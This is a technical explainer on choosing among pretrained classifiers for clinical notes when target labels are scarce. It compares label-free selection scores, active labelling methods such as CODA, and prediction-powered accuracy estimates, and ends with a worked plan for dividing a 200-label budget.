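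| Classifier | Accuracy | Prediction entropy (lower is better) | Information maximisation (higher is better) | Soft neighbourhood density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 9.21 |
| B | 50% | 0.008 | 0.000 | 9.90 |
| C | 10% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 9.21 |

Two of the three scores favour B, and none can tell A from C.

### Prediction entropy

Prediction entropy measures how uncertain a classifier is on average:

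$$\text{Ent}_k=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{c}p_k(c\mid x_j)\ln p_k(c\mid x_j).$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain about every note and 0.69 if it always gives each class a probability of one half. The hospital would keep the candidate with the lowest entropy, assuming that a classifier confident on the target is usually right there.

B scores better because the formula treats each note separately and so doesn't penalize giving every note the same label. Entropy also depends on the scale of a classifier's confidence. Tripling A's log-odds would leave its labels unchanged but reduce its entropy from 0.325 to 0.010.

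Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested entropy as a way to select models in eleven medical scenarios. In four of them, the selected models had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that puts every case in one class scores exactly 50%. The paper does not report the models' predictions, but in three of the four scenarios the figure was 50.0% in all five data splits, which is hard to explain unless the models put every case in one class.

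A classifier can also be confidently wrong without putting everything in one class. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed this with two classes of artificial data. One network was trained on source data alone, and another was trained to produce similar features in both domains. The second network confidently assigned many target cases to the wrong class, so it scored better on entropy.

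### Information maximisation

Information maximisation, or InfoMax, adds a reward for using all the classes. Let $\bar p_k(c)$ be the average probability that candidate $k$ gives to class $c$ over all the notes. The score is

$$\text{IM}_k=-\sum_c \bar p_k(c)\ln \bar p_k(c)-\text{Ent}_k.$$

The first term is largest when the classifier uses every class equally often. Including it removes B's advantage, because B's average prediction is as one-sided as each single prediction, so the two terms cancel.

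The assumption is that the classes are about equally common in the target. Suppose instead that only 5% of the notes report an injury. A classifier that labels every note correctly with 99% confidence scores 0.17. Another that predicts an injury for half the notes, also with 99% confidence, scores 0.64, although it mislabels at least 45% of all the notes.

Hu, Luo and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, counted how often each score selected the worst candidate in the pool. Most of their pools had seven candidates, so random selection would pick the worst about 14% of the time. InfoMax picked the worst in 9 of the 131 tasks where both domains had the same classes, but in 12 of the 24 where the target lacked some source classes.

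If the hospital roughly knows its injury rate, it can count how many notes each classifier puts in each class and exclude the classifiers whose counts are far from that rate. This removes collapsed classifiers without favouring balanced ones, but a classifier can label the right number of notes as injuries and still choose the wrong notes.

### Soft neighbourhood density

Saito and colleagues designed their score to detect a model that breaks up groups of similar cases. It works as follows:

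1. Take a classifier's class probabilities for each note as a vector $f_i$, scaled to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity $S_{ij}=f_i\cdot f_j$ for every pair of notes.
3. Turn each note's similarities to the others into a probability distribution, $P_{ij}=\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)\big/\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(S_{il}/\tau)$, with $\tau=0.05$.
4. Compute the entropy of each note's distribution, average over the notes, and keep the candidate with the highest result:

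$$\text{SND}_k=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}.$$

Because $\tau$ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the closest neighbours, so the score is roughly the logarithm of the number of near-identical neighbours a note has. The assumption is that notes close together belong to the same class, and that a good model makes such groups tighter instead of splitting them.

Under classifier A, each note has 9,999 near-identical neighbours, which gives a score of $\ln 9{,}999=9.21$. Under B, all 19,999 other notes are neighbours, which gives 9.90, the highest score possible. Saito and colleagues warn that a model that gives every case the same output scores very high, and recommend checking that the model still fits the source training data. But a classifier could pass this check by labelling newspaper articles well and still give every clinical note the same label.

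In their own tests, selecting by the score was nearly as good as selecting with target labels in 80% of cases. But Hu and colleagues later found that it picked out the worst candidate in 33 of the 131 tasks with the same classes in both domains, more often than a random choice would.

### Agreement with an ensemble of the candidates

Hu and colleagues proposed EnsV, which scores each candidate using the whole pool. For each note, it averages the probabilities from all the candidates and takes the most probable class as the ensemble label. It then selects the candidate whose labels agree most often with the ensemble labels. This works if the candidates make different mistakes, so that averaging cancels them.

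Hu and colleagues support the method with an inequality for the log-loss on a case with true label $y$:

$$-\ln\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_k-\ln p_k(y\mid x)\;\le\;\max_k\big[-\ln p_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first step holds because $-\ln$ is convex, and the inequality is strict if the candidates give $y$ different probabilities. The ensemble therefore has a lower loss than the worst candidate. They conclude that EnsV is certain to avoid the worst candidate, but the inequality bounds the loss of the ensemble, not the loss of the candidate that agrees with it most.

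A pool containing only A and B shows the difference. The ensemble's average log-loss is 0.56, below B's 3.45. But on notes that A labels as injuries, the two models' average probability of an injury is only 45%, because B is so confident that there is no injury. The ensemble therefore labels every note "no injury", B agrees with it completely, and EnsV selects B. Hu and colleagues list a pool of one good and one poor model as a limitation, along with pools in which most candidates are poor.

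In the reported experiments, however, EnsV never chose the worst candidate in 172 tasks. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, the models it chose averaged 70.4% accuracy over six adaptation methods, against 70.7% for the best candidates and 60.3% for the worst. In another test, which started with one good model and added 27 inferior ones in turn, its choices stayed above the median of the pool.

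These pools suited the method because the candidates usually differed in one setting of one training method and most were reasonable. The hospital's classifiers were all trained on newspapers and may share mistakes about clinical notes. If nine of the dozen misread the same abbreviation, EnsV rewards their agreement and lowers the scores of the three that read it correctly. CODA, Kay and colleagues' labelling method, also starts from the candidates' consensus but corrects it with labels.

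### Pseudo-labels from a separate model

Another approach is to estimate the missing labels with a model outside the pool. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) proposes this for choosing among predictors, settings or checkpoints. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, describe a procedure of the same kind in detail. They train the candidates on half of the labelled source data and a separate "imputation model" on the other half. The hospital's classifiers are already trained, so it would proceed like this:

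1. Train the imputation model on labelled newspaper articles that no candidate has seen.
2. Run it on the clinical notes and record its probabilities $q(c\mid x_j)$ as pseudo-labels.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest log-loss against them:

$$\text{PL}_k=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_c q(c\mid x_j)\ln p_k(c\mid x_j).$$

Weill and Wang use probabilities instead of definite labels because rounding $q$ to 0 or 1 would favour candidates that make extremely confident predictions. A reasonable imputation model would also rank A above B and C, since it learned to identify injuries from real labels.

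Like importance weighting, the method assumes covariate shift and source data that include the kinds of input found in the target. Even then, the imputation model makes errors. Weill and Wang separate these into a random part of size $\sigma$ and a systematic part $b_j$ on each target case. Their bound on the chosen candidate's excess loss adds a penalty to the oracle's excess loss. Apart from constants and a smaller term, the penalty is

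$$\frac{\sigma^2\ln^2(K/\delta)}{m}+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_j^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated failure probability. If the random errors on different notes are largely independent, adding unlabelled notes shrinks the first term. It does not shrink the second, which is an average. The imputation model should therefore fit its training data flexibly, with little smoothing, even if that makes its individual predictions noisier. In a simulation with 16,000 source cases, the excess loss of the selected model was 0.011 with light smoothing of the imputation model and 0.114 with heavy smoothing.

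In Weill and Wang's hardest simulation, only about 38 of 32,000 source cases fell in the half of the input range that contained nearly all the target cases. The excess loss was 0.136 with source validation, 0.043 with pseudo-labels and 0.027 with the oracle. They also created a covariate shift in measurements of 900 raisins of two varieties. Over 100 random splits, the average log-loss was 0.502 with source validation, 0.469 with the better of two importance-weighting methods, 0.428 with pseudo-labels and 0.373 with target labels. Pseudo-labels closed a little over half the gap between source validation and target labels.

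Both tests satisfied the covariate shift assumption by construction. Weill and Wang state that their guarantees do not cover concept shift. In the example of the old injuries, the imputation model would learn the newspapers' rule, and the pseudo-labels would favour classifiers that follow it.

### Why every label-free score needs an assumption

Two classifiers in a two-label task might disagree on a share $d$ of the notes. The first could be right on every disputed note in one possible hospital, and the second in another, with identical notes, predictions and newspaper labels in both. Any label-free score would then have the same value in both hospitals and lead to the same choice, which would have a regret of $d$ in one of them.

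Choosing at random does not avoid this. If a rule picks the first classifier with probability $r$, its expected regret is $(1-r)d$ in the first hospital and $rd$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $d/2$, and a coin toss gives exactly $d/2$ in both hospitals. For two classifiers that disagree on 10% of the notes, no label-free rule can guarantee an expected regret below 5 percentage points, however many unlabelled notes it uses.

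*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David et al., 2010) proves related results about learning a classifier for a new domain. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves related results about estimating a classifier's accuracy there.

Assuming covariate shift rules out one of the two hospitals if the labelled newspaper articles include texts like the disputed notes, because those texts then have the same labels in both domains. If the dispute is about abbreviations that no newspaper uses, the assumption rules out neither hospital. A label-free score may still work well, but only tests on labelled benchmarks can show how often its assumption holds.

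### Early benchmarks

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim began this kind of testing in two studies published in 2021 and 2022. Ericsson and colleagues summarise the studies as finding that published adaptation methods had used very different selection criteria, that the criterion's effect on results was large relative to that of the adaptation method, and that no label-free score correlated strongly with target accuracy.

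Ericsson and colleagues extended this work in 2023 to 15 label-free scores. Across six adaptation methods and 21 pairs of source and target domains, oracle selection gave an average accuracy of 69.9%. The best score, a clustering measure called V-measure, gave 66.3%, and source validation gave 65.6%. InfoMax gave 64.5%, entropy 62.1% and soft neighbourhood density 34.5%.

The scores could also fail to reject a badly damaged model. In one test, two methods adapted a model to each small batch of Office-Home images before labelling that batch. Selecting by entropy yielded versions with accuracies of 2.4% and 7.5%, although the pool included the unadapted model, which had an accuracy of 57%.

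Ericsson and colleagues also found that the best scores worked better when computed on target data that the adaptation had not used. If the hospital adapts its classifiers to some of its notes, it should compute the scores on the rest.

### Choosing among 80,000 medical models

Xiong and colleagues' study is the closest to the hospital's problem. They trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms on nine medical data sets. The models had to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from a different study, pneumonia in a different collection of chest X-rays, or glaucoma in a different type of retinal image. Each algorithm produced 150 candidates per scenario, with 50 checkpoints from each of three settings.

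They applied 13 label-free scores. Four used labelled source data, including importance weighting and Deep Embedded Validation. The other nine, including entropy, InfoMax and soft neighbourhood density, used the models' behaviour on the target. The 13 scores did not include EnsV or pseudo-label validation.

The pools usually contained a good model. Oracle selection across all the algorithms gave an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 79.9% for the best models trained without adaptation. But selecting with the best label-free score in each scenario fell short of the oracle by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6.

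A hospital would do worse than this, because it would need target labels to know which score is best in a scenario. Averaging each score's published results over all eleven scenarios gives a fairer comparison. The best single score was a variant of Deep Embedded Validation, which averaged 74.2%, about 10 points below the oracle. InfoMax averaged 71.5%, soft neighbourhood density 69.9% and entropy 54.1%.

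Chance probably explains some of the gap. The target sets for brain scans had only about 100 cases, and the oracle's accuracy is inflated because it is the highest of more than 1,000 measured on them. But the X-ray and eye collections were much larger, and the best label-free score in each scenario was still 5.6 points behind the oracle.

The scores were particularly unreliable for comparing models trained with different algorithms. In one brain-scan scenario, source validation had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among one algorithm's checkpoints, but −0.04 among the ten highest-scoring checkpoints from every algorithm. Keeping only high scorers itself lowers the correlation, but a user has to choose among those candidates. Reliability also varied by algorithm. In one retinal scenario, a score based on the matrix of predictions had a correlation of 0.88 for one algorithm and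 −0.42 for another.

Xiong and colleagues tried two ways to narrow the gap. In the first, they used every score to choose one checkpoint from each algorithm, then averaged the predictions of all the chosen models. In the second, they labelled a few target cases and kept the candidate with the highest accuracy on them, averaged over ten random draws. They labelled 5 to 25 brain scans, or 1% to 5% of the cases in the other scenarios. The table separates the two groups and gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

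| Selection | Brain scans (5 scenarios) | X-rays and eyes (6 scenarios) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 92.5 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| Best label-free score in each scenario | 85.2 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Best single label-free score overall | 83.1 | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| Ensemble | 87.6 | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| Fewest target labels (5 scans or 1%) | 79.0 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
| Most target labels (25 scans or 5%) | 84.6 | 75.3 | 79.5 |

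The ensemble did about as well as the best score in each scenario, and using it doesn't require knowing which score is best. On brain scans, it was 3 points better than selection with 25 labels. But it requires running many models on every case, and it failed on one pair of X-ray collections, where it reached 55.1% compared with the oracle's 82.9%. Nine of the 13 scores had chosen models below 60% there, so many of the models in the average were probably poor. Labelling 1% of the cases was enough to find a model that reached 77.1%.

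Five labelled scans were too few to choose well from such a large pool, and selecting with them gave a worse result than using the best single label-free score. Selecting with 25 labelled scans gave a slightly better result than that score, but the comparison favours the labels a little because the labelled scans came from the same set of about 100 used to measure accuracy. Up to a quarter of the test cases had therefore already influenced the choice.

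On X-rays and eye images, even the smallest label budget beat the best single score by 4.5 points, and the largest came within 2.6 points of the oracle. But these budgets could be much larger than the hospital's. Xiong and colleagues report that 1% of one X-ray collection is more than 260 images. They suggest that choosing which cases to label, instead of drawing them at random, might give the same accuracy with fewer labels.

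## Dividing a small label budget and checking the choice

A hospital that can label only 200 of its 20,000 unlabelled notes can use the full collection to decide which ones to label. A label helps to rank two classifiers only if exactly one of them is right about the note. The earlier pair of classifiers are 3 points apart and disagree on 10% of notes. On those 2,000 notes, the better one is right 65% of the time. If the hospital labels 50 of them at random, the better classifier scores higher about 99% of the time. If it draws the 50 notes from the whole collection instead, the figure is 75%, and it would need more than 500 labels to reach 99%.

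The disputed notes can also be used to estimate the gap in accuracy. If one classifier is right on 33 of the 50 and the other on 17, the estimate is 10% × (66% − 34%), or 3.2 points.

With a dozen candidates, each pair disagrees on different notes, and a note on which only two poor candidates disagree is not worth labelling. Active model selection methods therefore keep a running estimate of which candidates could still be the best, and choose notes to label on which those candidates disagree.

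### CODA

CODA, the method that Kay and colleagues proposed, adapts a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene for combining the opinions of several doctors. It describes each classifier by a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each predicted class given each true class. It then works as follows:

1. Add up all the candidates' probabilities for each note and take the most probable class as the consensus label.
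2. Compare each candidate's predictions with the consensus labels to get a first estimate $\hat M_k$ of its confusion matrix, and blend this with a fixed matrix that assumes 50% accuracy in every class. The result is a set of prior counts, so the matrix starts out uncertain.
3. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the best. If $f_k$ is the density of candidate $k$'s accuracy under the current counts and $F_l$ is the cumulative distribution for candidate $l$, this probability is

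$$P_{\text{best}}(k)=\int_0^1 f_k(a)\prod_{l\neq k}F_l(a)\,da.$$

4. For every unlabelled note, calculate how much its label would be expected to reduce the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of these probabilities:

$$\text{gain}(x_i)=\mathcal{H}(P_{\text{best}})-\sum_c \hat\pi(c\mid x_i)\,\mathcal{H}(P_{\text{best}}^{c}),$$

where $\hat\pi(c\mid x_i)$ is the current probability that the note belongs to class $c$, and $P_{\text{best}}^{c}$ is what the probabilities would become if it did.

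5. Ask the physician to label the note with the largest gain. For each candidate, add 0.01 to the count for that true class and the class the candidate predicted. Return to step 3.

Suppose two candidates remain, with probabilities of 60% and 40% of being the best. A disputed note has two possible labels, both equally likely. One would change the probabilities to 75% and 25%, and the other would change them to 45% and 55%. Labelling the note would reduce the entropy from 0.673 nats to an average of 0.625, a gain of 0.048. A note whose label would not change the probabilities has a gain of zero.

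Kay and colleagues compared CODA with five other ways of using labels on 26 tasks, with more than 3,500 models in total. Random sampling and uncertainty sampling (which labels the notes with the least certain average prediction) both choose the candidate with the highest accuracy so far. Active Testing and VMA pick notes at random, with informative notes more likely to be picked, then reweight the results. ModelSelector keeps a probability for each candidate and raises it by a fixed factor after every correct answer.

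CODA had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the tasks. It needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within a point of the best on more than half of them, and Kay and colleagues put the saving in labels at upwards of 70% compared with the previous best method. Removing the consensus prior made the early choices much worse. Averaging the published regrets over all 26 tasks gives these figures, in percentage points:

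| Method | After 50 labels | After 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Active Testing | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| VMA | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| ModelSelector | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| CODA | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Random sampling does fairly well, so CODA reduces the number of labels needed by much more than it improves accuracy. The last figure for CODA comes almost entirely from one task, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. CODA's regret on CoLA was 0.4 points after 50 labels and 56.0 after 100. Without CoLA, its average regret after 100 labels is 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for random sampling.

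On CoLA, CODA had switched to a classifier that gives every sentence the same label. CODA had overestimated how balanced the two classes were, so it gave too little weight to accuracy on the larger class. It also did badly on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The best model was 98% accurate on the larger class and 54% on the smaller one, and CODA gave the smaller class too much weight. CODA did well on wildlife photographs with very uneven classes, so imbalance alone does not cause the failure.

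Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure on one pool of models for grading eye disease. Both CODA and ModelSelector found the best model with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels both switched to one that was 30% worse. CODA is nearly deterministic, so running it again would repeat the mistake instead of exposing it.

If only 5% of the hospital's notes report an injury, its data has the same kind of imbalance, so the hospital should exclude collapsed classifiers before it starts and check the final choice on notes that CODA did not pick.

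### Selecting models that write text

A language model's answer to an open question can be partly right, and there is no fixed list of classes over which to calculate the expected gain. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, replace the list with the candidates' own answers. Their method, SELECT-LLM, starts with equal probabilities $P_k$ that each model is the best. It then asks for a reference answer to the question $q$ with the lowest value of

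$$\sum_j\sum_k P_j\,P_k\,s\big(h_j(q),h_k(q)\big),$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two answers, for example by their shared words. The sum is low when models that could still be the best give different answers. Once the reference answer $r$ arrives, the method multiplies each $P_k$ by $\exp(s(r,h_k(q))/\tau)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how fast the probabilities move. If an answer scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is 2, a correct answer raises a model's odds against one that was wrong by a factor of 1.65.

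Durmazkeser and colleagues tested SELECT-LLM on 23 data sets with 156 models. The tasks included summaries, translation, mathematics and questions about images. The five baselines were random sampling, two rules based on disagreement, and two methods that reduce the variance of estimated scores. They counted the reference answers each method needed before it found the best model in all 1,000 repeated draws of questions. SELECT-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer than the strongest baseline on each data set. When a model slightly below the best was good enough, SELECT-LLM needed fewer reference answers in 68 of 69 comparisons, by up to 84.8%.

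SELECT-LLM's early choices were riskier than the baselines' on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when SELECT-LLM had enough labels to find the best model in 70% of draws, its worst 5% of draws picked a model at least 14.4% below the best. With the same number of labels, the baselines' worst 5% picked models at least 2.0% to 2.6% below the best. SELECT-LLM has no stopping rule, so a user cannot tell whether this early stage is over.

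Online LLM Picker (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026, *Which LLM to pick?*) handles questions that arrive one at a time, when the user must decide immediately whether to request a label. It treats each model's answer in turn as if it were correct and calculates how much the models' losses would then vary. It multiplies the largest of these variances by a measure of how uncertain the choice of model still is. The product is the probability of requesting a label, subject to a minimum that shrinks over time. If all the answers are identical, the method never requests a label.

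When a question is labelled, the method divides each model's loss on it by the probability that it would be selected for labelling. A labelled question that had a 10% chance of selection therefore counts ten times, to represent itself and the nine similar questions that went unlabelled.

In tests on ten data sets and more than 130 models, Online LLM Picker needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best of four baselines to find the best model in every run. The largest saving was on a set of reading questions, where it labelled 17% of the stream and the best baseline labelled 60%. On grammar correction the saving was 0.67%. Finding the best model in every run still required labelling between 13% and 84% of the stream, depending on the data set. When a model within 2.5% of the best was acceptable, the method needed more labels than the best baseline on two data sets.

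### Chosen notes give a false accuracy

Labels chosen to separate the candidates give a poor estimate of each one's accuracy. Suppose classifier A is right on 85% of all notes, B is right on 82%, and they disagree on 10%. A is right on only 65% of the notes where they disagree, so a hospital that reported this figure as A's accuracy would understate it by 20 points. The estimate can also be too high if the method happens to choose notes that are easier than average for the winning classifier.

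Weighting removes the bias if every note had a known, non-zero chance of being labelled. If the hospital labels 50 disputed and 50 undisputed notes, each drawn at random, it can multiply A's accuracy on the disputed notes by 10% and on the undisputed notes by 90%, then add the results. On average, this gives 0.10 × 65% + 0.90 × 87.2% = 85%. The estimate is less precise than one from 100 notes drawn at random from the whole collection, with a standard error of 4.3 points instead of 3.6. But the split sample is better for choosing between the models, because A scores higher than B on the 50 disputed notes 99% of the time, compared with 83% of the time on the 100 random notes.

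CODA always picks the note with the largest gain, so every other note has no chance of being picked next and no weights can correct the estimate. Active Testing keeps track of its selection probabilities, but Kay and colleagues point out that such weighted estimates vary widely until many labels have accumulated. A separate random sample is simpler and needs no weights.

### Getting more from a random sample

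Even in a random sample, the unlabelled notes can reduce the noise. Prediction-powered inference first predicts the quantity of interest on all the unlabelled notes, then uses the labelled ones to correct the prediction. Let $\bar Z$ be the average result on the labelled cases, and let $\bar g_L$ and $\bar g_U$ be the average predictions on the labelled and the unlabelled cases. The estimate given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is then

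$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g_U+\big(\bar Z-\lambda\,\bar g_L\big),$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions get.

For a classifier's accuracy, $\bar Z$ is the share of labelled notes that it gets right, and the prediction $g$ for each note can be the classifier's confidence. Suppose the average confidence is 88% on the unlabelled notes and 89% on the labelled ones, and the classifier gets 85% of the labelled notes right. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 88 + (85 − 89) = 84%. The second term subtracts the classifier's 4-point overconfidence on the labelled notes. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however bad the prediction, provided the labelled notes are a random sample of the target.

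The gain depends on how well $g$ predicts individual successes and failures. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction explains. If confidence explains 20% of the variation in correctness, 60 labels are about as useful as 75 would be without the prediction. The formulas become noticeably inaccurate below 20 labels.

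Using predictions can increase the number of labels needed if the predictions are poor or there are too few unlabelled cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports a deforestation study in which a weak predictor raised the number of labels needed for the same conclusion from 35 to 40. In a protein study with only 1,000 unlabelled cases, the number rose from 652 to 869. A well-chosen $\lambda$ avoids such increases by giving weak predictions little weight, and the hospital's 20,000 notes should be enough to avoid the second problem.

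Researchers working with medical records have used unlabelled cases to help evaluate classifiers. In *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance*, Gronsbell and Cai (2017) proposed a two-step method and showed that, in large samples, its estimates always have lower variance than estimates from labels alone if the model behind it is correctly specified.

In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) score the candidates using all their predictions together. For each note, a vector $s$ contains the probabilities that the candidates assign to it. The method fits a mixture, $p(s)=\sum_y p(y)\,p(s\mid y)$, with one component per class. It keeps the labelled notes in their true class and uses EM to assign the others. It then draws a label for each unlabelled note from $p(y\mid s)$, scores every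 candidate against the drawn and real labels, and averages the scores over many draws.

With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, this method estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average over five tasks, including three that used hospital records. The next best method was off by 3.4 points. Compared with using labels alone, the method reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100, so with 200 labels the hospital should expect a modest gain. Shanmugam and colleagues measured errors in the estimated scores, but not the regret from choosing the candidate with the highest estimated score.

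The method fits the mixture mainly by the likelihood of unlabelled data, so it shares a weakness with likelihood selection. If all the candidates make the same mistake about an abbreviation, their vectors for notes containing it may look like those of another class, and only labels on such notes can correct the mistake. All the experiments drew the labelled and unlabelled cases from the same distribution, so labelled newspaper articles cannot replace labelled notes here.

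### Rehearsing on labelled source domains

The hospital can test a label-free score on labelled data before trusting it. Suppose the hospital has labelled police reports and insurance letters that no candidate used in training. It treats the police reports as the target, hides their labels, and records which candidate each criterion selects. For supervised selection, it draws many samples of 140 labels. It then uses all the labels to calculate each criterion's regret, and repeats the exercise with the insurance letters.

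Kay and colleagues published results for four kinds of picture that can be used to test the rehearsal itself. Each task had 200 candidate models and moved them from one kind of picture to another. The table gives the average regret, in points, for each target. The last row uses CODA's consensus prior without any labels.

| Criterion | Photographs | Clip art | Paintings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
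| Source validation | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 16.4 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Entropy | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| EnsV | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CODA's prior | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the sketches are the real target and have no labels. Among the six tasks that involve only the other three kinds of picture, CODA's prior has the lowest average regret, and it is also the best criterion on the sketches. Repeating this with each kind of picture as the target gives the same choice. CODA's prior is the best criterion for three of the four targets, and for clip art it is 0.2 points worse than EnsV.

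A rehearsal on a single task could have been badly misleading. For models moved from photographs to clip art, entropy had the lowest regret, at 0.3 points, but its regret averaged 4.8 points on the other 11 tasks.

Success on one family of tasks also does not carry over to another. Over the 12 picture tasks, CODA's prior had an average regret of 1.1 points without labels, lower than the 2.0 points for 50 random labels. But its regret was 11.3 points on a set of tissue images and 14.8 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Lin and colleagues found that the same score can succeed on one pool of programs and fail on another from the same data set, which is a further reason to rehearse with the actual candidates.

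Two source domains still provide only weak evidence. If likelihood picks the better of two candidates on both police reports and insurance letters, choosing at random would have done the same a quarter of the time. A rehearsal also cannot reveal a difference that exists only in the target, such as abbreviations found nowhere else or a different rule for counting old injuries. It can give the hospital a reason to reject a criterion, but the hospital still needs target labels even if the result is good.

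### One selection from start to finish

Suppose the hospital has 12 generative classifiers, 20,000 unlabelled notes of which roughly 30% report an injury, and money for 200 labels. It cannot retrain the classifiers, so none of the labels has a better use in training. It divides the budget like this:

| Stage | Labels | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions on all the notes | 0 | 9 |
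| Discard clear losers | 40 from random notes | 6 |
| Choose among the rest | 100 from disputed notes | 1 |
| Confirm the choice | 60 from random notes | 1 |

The hospital first draws the 60 confirmation notes at random from all 20,000 and sets them aside. If it drew them last, from the notes left over from the earlier stages, the sample would contain too few disputed notes.

It then runs every classifier on the remaining notes. Two predict an injury in fewer than 2% of notes, far below the expected 30%, so it drops both. Another two give different predictions on only 0.5% of notes, so it keeps the cheaper one. Nine candidates are left.

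A physician labels 40 random notes without seeing any predictions. The best candidate model gets 34 right, and three others get 26 or fewer. The hospital discards those three because each trails the leader by at least 20 percentage points, with a paired standard error of about 8 points. It keeps a candidate that gets 30 right because a 10-point deficit on 40 notes could easily be chance.

The six remaining candidates disagree on about 4,000 of the notes, and the hospital draws 100 of these at random for labelling. This method is cruder than CODA but more robust, because the candidates rank in the same order on the disputed notes as on all the notes. For ranking, these 100 labels are about as informative as 500 drawn at random from all the notes.

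Classifier F gets 64 of the disputed notes right, G gets 57, and the others get 50 or fewer. F is right and G wrong on 20 notes, and G is right and F wrong on 13. With a uniform prior on F's share of these 33 notes, the probability that F is better than G is about 89%. The estimated gap over all notes is 7% of 20%, or 1.4 percentage points. If that is the true gap, 140 random labels would have put F ahead of G only about 74% of the time.

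The hospital now commits to F and scores it on the 60 confirmation notes. F gets 51 right, or 85%, with a standard error of 4.6 points and a Wilson interval from 74% to 92%. Because these notes had no part in the choice, this score isn't inflated the way a winner's selection score is. If the hospital had set a minimum accuracy of 80%, the probability that F meets it would be about 80%, again with a uniform prior. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missed injury would do. About 18 of the 60 notes report an injury, so the sample measures F's recall even less precisely, with a standard error of more than 9 points at a recall of 80%.

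Sixty notes are enough to reveal a failure as severe as CODA's on CoLA, but too few to compare F with G, because the paired standard error of their difference is about 3.3 points. If F had scored 67%, the hospital should not have switched to G and reported G's score on the same notes. Those notes would then have been used to select G, so the hospital would have needed a fresh sample to confirm it. A score that low would also suggest that the whole pool of models is poor and that the next labels should go to training.

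### When likelihood and labels disagree

If G gives the notes a higher likelihood than F does, the hospital should first look for causes that would make likelihood irrelevant, such as a different training objective or repeated passages that G happens to predict well. If it finds one, it can ignore the likelihoods.

If it finds none, the rehearsal shows how much weight they deserve. Suppose likelihood picked the better of two candidates 60% of the time on the source domains. That gives G prior odds of 1.5 to 1. The labelled notes favour F by about 7.7 to 1, so the combined odds are about 5 to 1 for F, a probability of 84%. This assumes that the 60% rate also holds for clinical notes, which a rehearsal on two or three domains cannot establish. Likelihood would have to pick the better candidate almost 90% of the time to cancel the evidence from the labels, and it did not come close to that rate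 in any experiment that applied both criteria to the same candidates.

Likelihood can outweigh the labels when there are only a handful of them. If F alone were right on two notes and G alone on one, the labels would favour F by only 2.2 to 1. If likelihood favoured G and had picked the better model in 75% of rehearsals, the combined evidence would favour G. Before choosing G on that basis, the hospital should label ten or twenty more notes on which F and G disagree.

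The hospital should, however, leave out a candidate that lost the random comparison by 20 points, even if likelihood ranks it first. No plausible record in rehearsal would outweigh that result.

### When the top candidates are tied

If F and G had each been the only one right on about the same number of notes, the difference between them would probably be small, and so would the loss from choosing the wrong one. It would take about 95 labels on disputed notes to pick the better of two classifiers with 95% reliability if they were 1 point apart and disagreed on 6% of notes. For most purposes, that money would be better spent on a larger confirmation sample.

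As with any tie, the hospital can choose the cheaper classifier. It can also compare the types of error. If F misses injuries and G reports injuries that did not happen, one may be more useful even if they are equally accurate. The hospital should decide which error matters more before it sees which classifier makes it. If it can run both, averaging their predictions may work better than using either alone.

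### When the target drifts

The chosen model can stop being the right choice if the hospital later adopts a new template for its notes or opens a children's ward. The hospital can watch for such changes without labels by tracking three numbers: the share of notes that F classifies as describing an injury, the disagreement rate between F and G, and the average likelihood of new notes in bits per byte. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to label new notes, but it does not show that F has become worse or that another candidate has become better.

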